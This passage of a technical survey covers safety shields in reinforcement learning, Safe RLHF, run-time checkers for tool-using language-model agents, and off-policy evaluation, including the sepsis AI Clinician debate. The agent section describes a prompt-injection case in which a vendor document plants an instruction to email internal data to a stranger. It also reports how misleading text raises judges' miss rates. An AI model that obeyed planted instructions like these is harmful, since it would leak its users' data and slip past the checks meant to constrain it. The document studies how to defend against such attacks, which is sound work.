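| C | risky | risky | 1, over the limit |

No shield can be both safe and permissive in this example. Policy C is unsafe, so a safe shield has to change what it does on at least one side. If the shield blocks the risky action on the left, it also blocks it for policy A, which makes the same choice after the same history. If it intervenes on the right, it also changes policy B. Policies A and B are both safe, so the shield is not permissive in either case.

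The shield's decision can depend only on the history of the current run and the agent's current choice. Whether a risk on the left is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right, and a run that goes left contains no information about that. Heck and colleagues construct a similar five-state example for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0, policies A and B are also unsafe, so the conflict disappears.

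### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield can make up for the missing information with an assumption. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues uses the best case, in which the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere outside the observed run. It adds up the risk the agent has incurred:

incurred risk = Σ (probability of reaching the step) × (lowest attainable risk after the choice − lowest attainable risk before it)

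A choice passes if the total is no more than the limit minus the lowest risk attainable at the start. In the coin-toss example, the risky action on the left adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, exactly the allowance. The same is true on the right, so policy C passes even though it makes disaster certain. The optimistic shield is permissive because it intervenes only when the observed choices no longer fit any safe policy.

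The pessimistic shield allows a choice only if the limit would hold in the worst case. It blocks the risky action on both sides, so it is safe but rules out policies A and B. The three-stage run shows the same contrast. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the first shortcut, the total risk is 0.145 without the second shortcut and 0.2305 with it. With a limit of 0.2, the optimistic shield allows the coin toss and the pessimistic shield blocks it.

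Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe, but allowing any additional policy would make them unsafe. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left and another only on the right. Others allow it with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. None is more permissive than the rest, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take risks.

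Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one. They approach it step by step, starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through the choices in a log of the agent's behaviour and allow each one if even the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit meets the limit. The order in which they consider choices matters, because allowing a useless one early can use up risk that a valuable one would need later.

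They also describe an online version, which starts with no log and updates the shield between episodes. Updating it during an episode would be unsafe. In the coin-toss example, a shield updated this way would allow the risky action on whichever side the run goes to.

The experiments covered a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks, each with three agents and three limits. The table shows some results for agents trained only for reward. Each cell gives the probability of failure and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

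| Shield | Power management, limit 5% | Smaller drone task, limit 20% | Larger drone task, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| Classical | 0%, allowed 77.1% | 0%, allowed 20.7% | 0%, allowed 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | 47.9%, allowed 100% | 24.0%, allowed 100% | 13.9%, allowed 91.5% |
| Built from logs | 5.0%, allowed 84.8% | 20.0%, allowed 65.6% | 20.0%, allowed 74.3% |
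| Built online | 4.7%, allowed 83.9% | 16.0%, allowed 53.8% | 19.7%, allowed 73.3% |

In the first two tasks, the additive δ-shield had no effect. In the larger drone task, it met the limit and allowed more actions than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The pessimistic shield permitted only the actions that the classical one did, and the optimistic shield was no better than the additive δ-shield.

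The shields built step by step were practical to run, handling at least 700 checks per second and using less than 500 MB of additional memory on models with up to about 87,000 states. In most cases, a shield built from logs came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. But all these calculations require the exact transition probabilities, which designers seldom have.

### Unknown probabilities

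A designer can use data to estimate a range for each unknown probability. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) construct shields that meet the safety limit for every combination of probabilities within those ranges.

Their shield gives the agent a budget, which limits the probability that it will violate the rule from then on. Whenever the agent acts, it must assign a new budget to each possible next state. The worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state's budget may be lower than the risk that is unavoidable there.

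In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5 and permits policy A, or do the reverse and follow policy B. If the probability of going left could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, assigning 1 to the left could use 0.55, which exceeds the budget. The agent can then assign at most 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91, to the left, so it may take the risky action there with at most that probability.

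Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield admits is safe and, under some conditions, that for every safe policy, the shield admits one that earns at least as much reward. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because their shield receives more information. The agent commits itself on both branches by dividing its budget before the coin toss, whereas the shields in the theorem have no access to the agent's plan for the other branch.

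The ranges come from repeated trials of every action in every state. If a transition never occurs in 10 trials, its probability could be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. After 20,000 trials without an occurrence, the upper bound falls to about 0.02%. The shield needs all its ranges to be correct at once, so each has to be wider. No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that do.

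In tests on streaming, grid-world and Pacman tasks, the robust shields met the required probability of safety at an overall confidence level of 95%. With little data, some ranges were too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. Shields built from single best estimates often earned more reward but frequently failed the requirement when samples were small or moderate. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so a single violation changed the result by almost 7 percentage points, and the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof. The method needs earlier records or a simulator, since trying every action on the real system would expose it to the dangers the shield is meant to prevent.

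Another approach is to learn how to recover from dangerous situations. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy solely for staying safe. The agent takes the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below that step's allowance. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. The allowances must add up to no more than the overall limit, which avoids the accumulation of risk that makes δ-shields fail. With a limit of 5% and 100 steps, an equal division allows 0.05% per step.

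Goodall and Belardinelli state in a theorem that the overall limit holds if the backup policy starts within it. As stated, this condition seems too weak. Suppose the limit is 5% and there are two steps, each with an allowance of 2.5%. If the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 4.9%, the backup policy acts and incurs that risk. If the task policy then proposes an action with a 2.4% risk, the shield allows it because the risk is below 2.5%, and the total risk comes to about 7.2%. The total risk is bounded instead by the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances, so the theorem's conclusion follows when the backup policy starts with no risk.

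RECREG can use known probabilities, estimate them from experience, or learn the risks directly. Only the version with known probabilities guarantees safety from the start of training. When the agent estimates the probabilities, the number of times it must try each action in each state grows with (H/ε)² times the number of states, where H is how many steps ahead the shield looks and ε is the allowed error. For H = 20 and ε = 0.01, (H/ε)² alone is 4 million.

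Goodall and Belardinelli compared the version of RECREG with known probabilities to ProbShield, which also makes the agent divide a risk budget among the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four test environments. Dividing a budget adds many options to every decision, which makes learning harder. In the streaming task, which required 96% safety, RECREG measured 95.1% (±0.9 points). In a grid task that required 99%, ProbShield measured 98.5% (±0.6 points). Both shortfalls are within the margin of error.

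### A guarantee about the model

The main objection to shields is that their guarantees apply to a model, and the real environment may differ from it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' proof, a violation can occur only after the environment has done something the model excludes. Their construction counts that event as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In effect, the shield then allows every action from that point on, so an engineer would be wise to use the mismatch as a signal to stop.

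One reply is that a shield needs a much simpler model than a controller does. The tank's shield relies on a few bounds and ignores energy use, which the agent can learn about by trial and error. Designers who distrust the model's probabilities can replace them with ranges or with an adversary that picks the worst outcome. These measures make the shield more cautious, but they fail if the bounds are wrong.

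*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses such bounds to enforce tasks with deadlines, such as returning to a charger that moves. The method corrects the agent's chosen movement whenever it would leave too little time to reach the target in the worst case. Suppose a drone flies at up to 5 metres per second, the wind can slow it by 1 metre per second, and a charger 60 metres away can move away at 1 metre per second. In the worst case, the drone closes the gap at 3 metres per second, so it must head back when 20 seconds remain. If the wind can slow it by 3 metres per second instead, a drone that leaves with 20 seconds remaining may end up 40 metres short. Yüksel and colleagues tested their method in simulation, using this simple model of motion.

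Writing the model also takes work. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shielding has rarely been used in reinforcement learning research, although its theory is well developed. They attribute this to the lack of convenient software and the expertise that modelling requires. Their Python library, Tempestpy, computes the risk of every action before training and adds the shield to a standard training environment. The user supplies a model, a safety property, a risk threshold and a function that translates the agent's observations into model states. The software generates the model automatically for a collection of small grid worlds, but the user must write it for other environments.

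Tempestpy applies its threshold to each action separately. In the three-stage run, a threshold of 0.2 would allow both shortcuts, since each has a risk of 0.19, and the total risk would again be 0.271. If no action meets the threshold, a preemptive shield allows the least risky ones. A user who needs to limit the risk of the whole run therefore can't do so just by entering that limit as the threshold.

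## Constraints on language-model agents

The shield for the water tank could look ahead because its designer knew the valve settings, the possible water levels and the bounds on the flows. Nobody has a comparable description for a language model that reads email, edits files and uses online services. Such an agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program. The model writes the arguments, such as an address and the text of a message, so the number of possible calls is unlimited. The agent's situation includes everything it has read and the contents of every system it can reach, and designers rarely have a model of how those systems or their users will respond.

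Designers can still limit such an agent by training the model to produce harmful outputs less often, or by checking each tool call against written rules before it runs.

### Training with a separate cost model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. This single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful.

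Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Their annotators ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x. The harmlessness data train a cost model C(x, y), with the safety labels fixing its zero point, so harmful answers should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The original aim was:

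maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y

Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here d sets a safety margin. They solved this problem with the Lagrangian method, adjusting the price of cost during training.

Limiting the average makes the requirement much weaker, because very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, which meets the limit when d is 0, although one answer in ten is harmful. If d is raised to 0.5, these answers no longer meet the limit, but the model could meet it again by lowering the cost of each harmless answer to −1.2 without changing the harmful one.

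Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with this method for three rounds. Human evaluators found the trained model significantly more helpful and harmless than the original. The method also handled the conflict between the two aims better than a fixed weighting.

Later researchers mostly kept reward and cost separate but changed the limit or the training procedure. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the limit on average cost as a relaxation of the real requirement and criticizes the memory and computation needed to train three models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than ordinary RLHF on several benchmarks.

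*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three other successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO turns the problem into supervised learning. The paper's own method does not change the model's weights, and instead balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

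Experiments that use the same learned cost model miss the same harms. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes a model with 70 million parameters using the original project's reward and cost models. Agents add a further difficulty because the harm in a tool call often depends on the circumstances. The same email can be harmless or a serious leak, depending on who receives it and where its contents came from.

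### One blocked email

A run-time checker checks an agent's individual calls. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, make the agent pause and ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have a language model re-examine the plan.

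Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a checker called FORGE whose rules can also take account of what influenced a call. Their main example goes as follows:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor.
2. The agent reads the document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger. FORGE has a record of the document as untrusted input.
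3. The agent reads an internal file, which FORGE has on record as sensitive.
4. The agent proposes an email to an outside address. Before the email leaves, FORGE assembles the relevant facts: the call sends something outside, and it depends on both the document and the file.
5. FORGE applies its rules. Anything that depends on untrusted input counts as tainted, and anything that depends on a sensitive file counts as carrying a secret. A third rule denies any external send that is both.
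6. The email meets all three conditions, so FORGE blocks it and tells the agent why.

The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases, in which the third one reads:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

A denial overrides any rule that would allow the call. FORGE records only what may have influenced the email, so it does not need to determine whether the model followed the planted instruction. As a result, it can also block a harmless email that the agent writes after reading both files.

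The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the checker, the recorded facts are correct, and the rules express what the user wants. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE was about as secure as an existing method based on information flow and let agents complete substantially more tasks.

### What a rule can refer to

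A rule about a single call, such as the one for transfers, cannot distinguish the blocked email from a harmless one if they differ only in what the agent read earlier. Other rules refer to the history of the run. *ShieldAgent* (2025) stores recent interactions and plans a series of checks to decide whether each condition of a rule is true. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) express requirements such as "every deletion needs an earlier approval" in a temporal logic that can also set time limits, such as requiring consent to be less than 24 hours old.

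*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tracks information as it moves between files. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then tries to upload the report again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the label marking the inventory as sensitive passes to the report when the agent copies the data, however many intermediate files the data goes through. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes which files and network connections the command uses, and makes the changes permanent only if the rules permit them.

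Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. It blocked every attack within its scope and raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless runs in one benchmark and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes attacks that involve databases or background programs Tether cannot trace, although it can detect and block contact with them. It also excludes attacks that are harmful only in their meaning and break no rule about files or networks. The result therefore supports the tracking method but does not show what share of all attacks Tether would stop.

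A rule that depends on earlier events works only if the record includes those events. Kekatos and colleagues checked existing records of AgentDojo runs against five general rules. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The records contained no approvals, so a rule requiring approval before a payment flagged every payment. More specific rules, such as checking where a payee's details came from, better separated attacks from harmless runs, but an attacker who can write into the record can make them give wrong results. Kekatos and colleagues fixed the weakness they had tested by tying each detail to the lookup that produced it.

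The rules also have to be written, and language models make mistakes when they write them. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model generate rules for simulated household robots. About 96% of what those rules flagged was truly hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, so the figure may be out of date, but a checker that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule would still give false assurance.

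### The limits of checking before acting

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray (2026) asks which rules a checker could enforce even if it always judged the facts correctly. The checker, or gate, receives the proposed call and the history of completed calls, and must decide before the proposed call has an irreversible effect. Like a classical shield, the gate must be both safe and permissive. Ray proves this is possible for exactly those rules whose violations show up after finitely many steps, provided the gate has enough memory to recognise them.

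The gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers. If the cap is $500 per recipient and the agent has already sent someone $450 that day, the gate allows another $50 but blocks $60. It can also enforce "Send nothing after the user withdraws access." The tank's shield had to look ahead because leaving the valve alone could itself cause an overflow. The gate doesn't need to, because a blocked call has no outside effect and so cannot break a rule of this kind.

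A gate that must immediately allow or block each action cannot enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. A system that could hold payments until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem.

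Ray also considers whether a program can tell in advance if a set of rules could ever block anything, which would be a useful check for mistakes. No program can do this in general if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can always do it if the counters only increase and are compared only with fixed limits. Such rules can still express spending caps, withdrawn access and a requirement to log in before reading data.

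Many important rules depend on a judgment that can be wrong, such as whether an email contains personal information. A judge that misses fewer violations will usually block more harmless calls, and no way of combining its outputs can improve on the best trade-off its information allows. Misses also add up over a run, just as the risks allowed by a δ-shield do. If a judge misses each violation with probability 0.05, independently of the others, it will miss at least one of ten violations about 40% of the time.

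Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. When he calibrated the judges to miss at most 5% of violations, they all had to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this result, because each calibration used half of the violations, fewer than the 19 examples the standard method needs to certify a 5% miss rate even for a judge that makes no mistakes. The result at a 10% limit is more informative, with one of the better judges missing 1% of violations but blocking 78% of the harmless instructions. In a separate test, adding a short misleading passage to the text shown to the judges raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 by 20 to 60 percentage points.

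A gate changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a blocked call, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Records of unguarded runs look the same for both, so an evaluator has to run the agent again with the gate in place. The replays by Kekatos and colleagues therefore measure what their rules would flag, but not how an agent would respond.

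### Safe steps and finished tasks

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions in their household tasks, adding only milliseconds of delay. A checker that blocked every action would do at least as well on these measures. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore distinguishes finishing a task safely from stopping without harm. A common measure of both safety and completion is the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule.

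Ray's reruns show how much the two can differ. An agent based on a small model attempted AgentDojo tasks 949 times with each type of gate and 949 times without one.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Light | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks but also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than a quarter. The light gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a further comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it, which confirms that blocking a call can lead an agent to take different and sometimes worse actions.

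*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents had to follow procedures such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. The study used two fairly small models on 165 tasks, for 2,970 runs. One version of each agent acted directly, while another added a planning step and a checker with access to the rules. The checker could reject a proposal and return it for revision.

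| Model and setting | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the checking process intercepted up to 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Versions with a checker also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

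This is good evidence that blocking unsafe steps does not necessarily lead to safely completed tasks. It does not show that checkers make safe completion rarer, because safe success was also close to zero without the checker. The 94.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that nearly all the tasks GPT-OSS-20B completed in the shop still involved a violation. A possible explanation is that the checker and the later audit applied different standards. Most of the violations the audit found in the shop involved details that did not come from the customer or the records, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that checkers of this type struggle to verify where a detail came from.

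They attribute the low safe success mainly to agents' inability to find a permitted alternative after a rejection. Their own figures suggest a smaller effect, since runs with rejections but no technical errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Most runs failed even without rejections or technical errors. Dantas and colleagues call the gap the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, but caution that it rests on a single study and needs replication.

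*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) provides a second test, with a more capable agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It takes ordinary computer tasks that the agent could already complete and changes the environment so that a careless approach would do damage, while always leaving a safe way to finish. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the browser now also contains other history that the agent should leave alone.

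Without a guard, the agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With a guard based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and did not complete the other 2. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe. In a separate test, the guard classified 79.9% of 324 individual actions correctly, though it did much worse on actions from the altered tasks. In the 45 tasks, the main problem was that the guard failed to detect the danger, since most of the unsafe runs went ahead as before. With only 45 tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

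Enforcing constraints does not always reduce task completion. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which applies rules about the order of actions while the model is writing a tool call and steers the model towards a compliant call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C achieved full compliance in closed domains, where designers can write down the rules and the available actions in advance.

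## Estimating what another policy would have achieved

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. An evaluator can rerun a software agent with a checker in place to see what changes, but a hospital cannot treat the same patients again under a different policy, and trying an untested policy on new patients could harm them. The hospital can instead use its records of what its doctors did and how the patients fared.

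What the literature often calls counterfactual evaluation usually answers a question about an intervention, such as what average outcome a hospital should expect if it adopts a new policy. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, liken the difference in expected reward between two policies to an average treatment effect, which is what a randomised trial measures. An example of a counterfactual question is whether a particular patient who died would have lived under the new policy.

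### Weighting the records

Suppose a policy makes a single choice, and R is the resulting reward. The new policy's expected reward is the average reward of each action, weighted by how often the new policy takes it. Multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probabilities gives:

J(new) = Σ π_new(a) E[R | a] = Σ π_old(a) × (π_new(a) / π_old(a)) × E[R | a]

The last expression is an average over the old policy's decisions, with each reward multiplied by the weight w = π_new(a) / π_old(a). An evaluator can therefore estimate it by multiplying each recorded reward by its weight and taking the average, a method called importance weighting. If the choice depends on the situation s, the probabilities become π(a | s).

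For example, if the old policy chose A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the new policy would reverse these probabilities, each A case has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and each B case a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If 6 of the 8 A cases and both B cases in ten records succeeded, the estimated success rate of the new policy is (6 × 0.25 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 0.95, compared with 0.8 for the old one.

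If one of the B cases had failed, the estimate would have been 0.55. Changing the outcome of a single record can make the new policy look much worse than the old one instead of much better, because two records have most of the total weight. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100 / 32.5, so the ten records provide about as much information as three equally weighted ones.

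The method also needs overlap, which means the old policy must sometimes have taken each action the new one might take. If the old policy had never chosen B, the weight for B would require dividing by zero, and the records, however many there were, would contain no outcomes for B.

Chance can even produce impossible estimates. With seven A cases, five of them successful, and three B cases, all successful, the estimated success rate is 1.325. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives 0.96. However, the weighted estimate has some bias when the sample is small.

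### Adding a model of the outcome

A model-based estimator uses the records to predict the outcome of each action and averages the predictions, weighted by the new policy's probabilities. For longer runs, it can simulate the new policy step by step. Fitted Q evaluation instead learns to predict the total future reward of taking an action and then following the new policy. These estimates usually vary less than importance-weighted ones, but they assume accurate predictions for the actions the new policy prefers. If the old policy rarely took those actions, the model has to extrapolate. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of simulated patients, warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify the bias in clinical records.

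A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors. For a single decision, each record contributes:

Σ π_new(a | s) Q(s, a) + w × (R − Q(s, recorded action))

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted reward of action a. The average is right in expectation if either the predictions or the old policy's probabilities are correct. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended the method to sequences of decisions.

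Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.75 for A and 0.9 for B. Its estimate for the new policy is then 0.87. The correction from the ten records that gave 1.325 adds 0.11, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.98. The correction is smaller than the raw weighted rewards because the weights multiply only the model's errors. A doubly robust estimator still needs overlap, because the correction depends on the few B cases.

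### Long runs and hidden causes

When a run has several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights at each step. In a run of five choices between A and B, choosing B every time gives a weight of 4⁵ = 1,024. The new policy would produce such a run about a third of the time, but the old one produces it only once in 3,125 runs. A few hundred recorded runs will probably contain none.

If the new policy never randomises, every run in which the old policy made a different choice at any step gets a weight of zero. If the two policies agree 70% of the time at each step, independently, fewer than 1% of 13-step runs match throughout. Some estimators reduce this loss of data by weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it, but this does not help when the only reward comes at the end.

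Hidden causes are a separate problem that more data cannot solve. In the invented example below, half the patients have a mild illness and half a severe one, but the records omit severity. Treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups, and doctors mostly treat the severe cases.

| Illness | Share treated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 80% |
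| Severe | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Treating everyone would save 70% of patients, and treating nobody would save 60%. In the records, however, 58% of treated patients survive, compared with 72% of untreated ones. Importance weighting, a model and a doubly robust estimator would all estimate survival at 58% with treatment and 72% without, which would wrongly make treating nobody look better. Even a million records would only narrow the margin of error, without correcting these estimates.

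If the records included severity, any of these methods could compare cases of equal severity. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical test can show that the records contain every factor that influenced both the action and the outcome, so people who know the field have to judge this. The problem does not arise if the old policy was a program that logged its inputs and the probability of each action, because nothing outside the log could have influenced its choices.

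### A test before release

An estimate becomes a constraint when a new policy has to pass a test based on it. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues developed high-confidence off-policy evaluation for this purpose. As *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes their method, it calculates a confidence interval for the new policy's performance and judges the policy by the lower end. A release test can work as follows:

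1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the other to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ, for example 95%.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is above a set threshold, such as the old policy's performance. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

For a safety requirement, the test checks that an upper bound on expected cost is below the limit. It can therefore check a CMDP-style limit before the policy acts. The same test can enforce fairness requirements. Researchers call algorithms with this type of guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

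Strict bounds need a lot of data. Jiang and Li give one based on Hoeffding's inequality, under which an average of n independent values with range b is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within this distance of its expected value:

b × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

In the example with A and B, the weighted rewards range from 0 to 4. With ten records and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.72, too wide for the estimate of 0.95 to be useful. If the estimate stayed at 0.95 as the sample grew, raising the lower bound to the old policy's 0.8 would take about 1,300 records.

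Thomas and colleagues use a bound that takes the observed variance into account, which can be tighter. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use approximations, which *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) distinguishes from exact methods. One approximation is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing records and measures how much the estimate varies. Resampling adds no information about situations missing from the records, so the bootstrap interval can be far too narrow when overlap is poor.

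Even an exact guarantee covers only the average result, so a policy can pass while doing worse for some patients. The guarantee also assumes that the weights are correct, that no hidden causes distort the records, and that future cases resemble past ones. It limits how often the test passes a bad candidate, but it doesn't ensure that 95% of released policies are good, because if all the candidates are bad, every policy that passes is bad too. Testing many candidates on the same records also weakens the guarantee. Among 500 bad candidates with a 5% chance each of passing, about 25 will pass.

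### The dispute over sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy, the AI Clinician, on intensive-care records to recommend doses every four hours. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

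Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician from one hospital's records. They evaluated them with weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap, and selected the version with the highest 95% lower bound on its value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database, where the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the AI Clinician recommended.

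Using a separate database sensibly guarded against choosing a version out of 500 that had scored well by chance, but it does not solve the problems of overlap and hidden causes. The size of the estimated benefit is another reason for doubt. Even without discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, while 16.4% of patients in the test database died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new treatments to reduce sepsis mortality had all failed for 10 to 15 years. It would therefore be extraordinary to halve mortality by adjusting the doses of two familiar treatments.

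Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's five authors, had already shown how such evaluations can fail. They trained a similar policy on the same public database, MIMIC-III. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment the policy recommended throughout, so the estimate depended on those patients alone. They had also spent less time in intensive care, an average of about 15 hours compared with about 52 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

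One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never giving either treatment highest. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards that policy's estimate, and they were less ill to begin with. A model-based estimate valued the learned policy at about 70, although a value of 50 corresponded to no deaths in stays of average length.

Gottesman and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest where actual doses matched the learned policy's, but the same pattern appeared for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear right. This undermines the evidence for the AI Clinician that came from matching doses. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still evaluates policies by relating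 patients' outcomes to how closely their treatment agreed with the policy. This avoids having to compare policies trained on different rewards, but hidden differences in severity can still distort the result.

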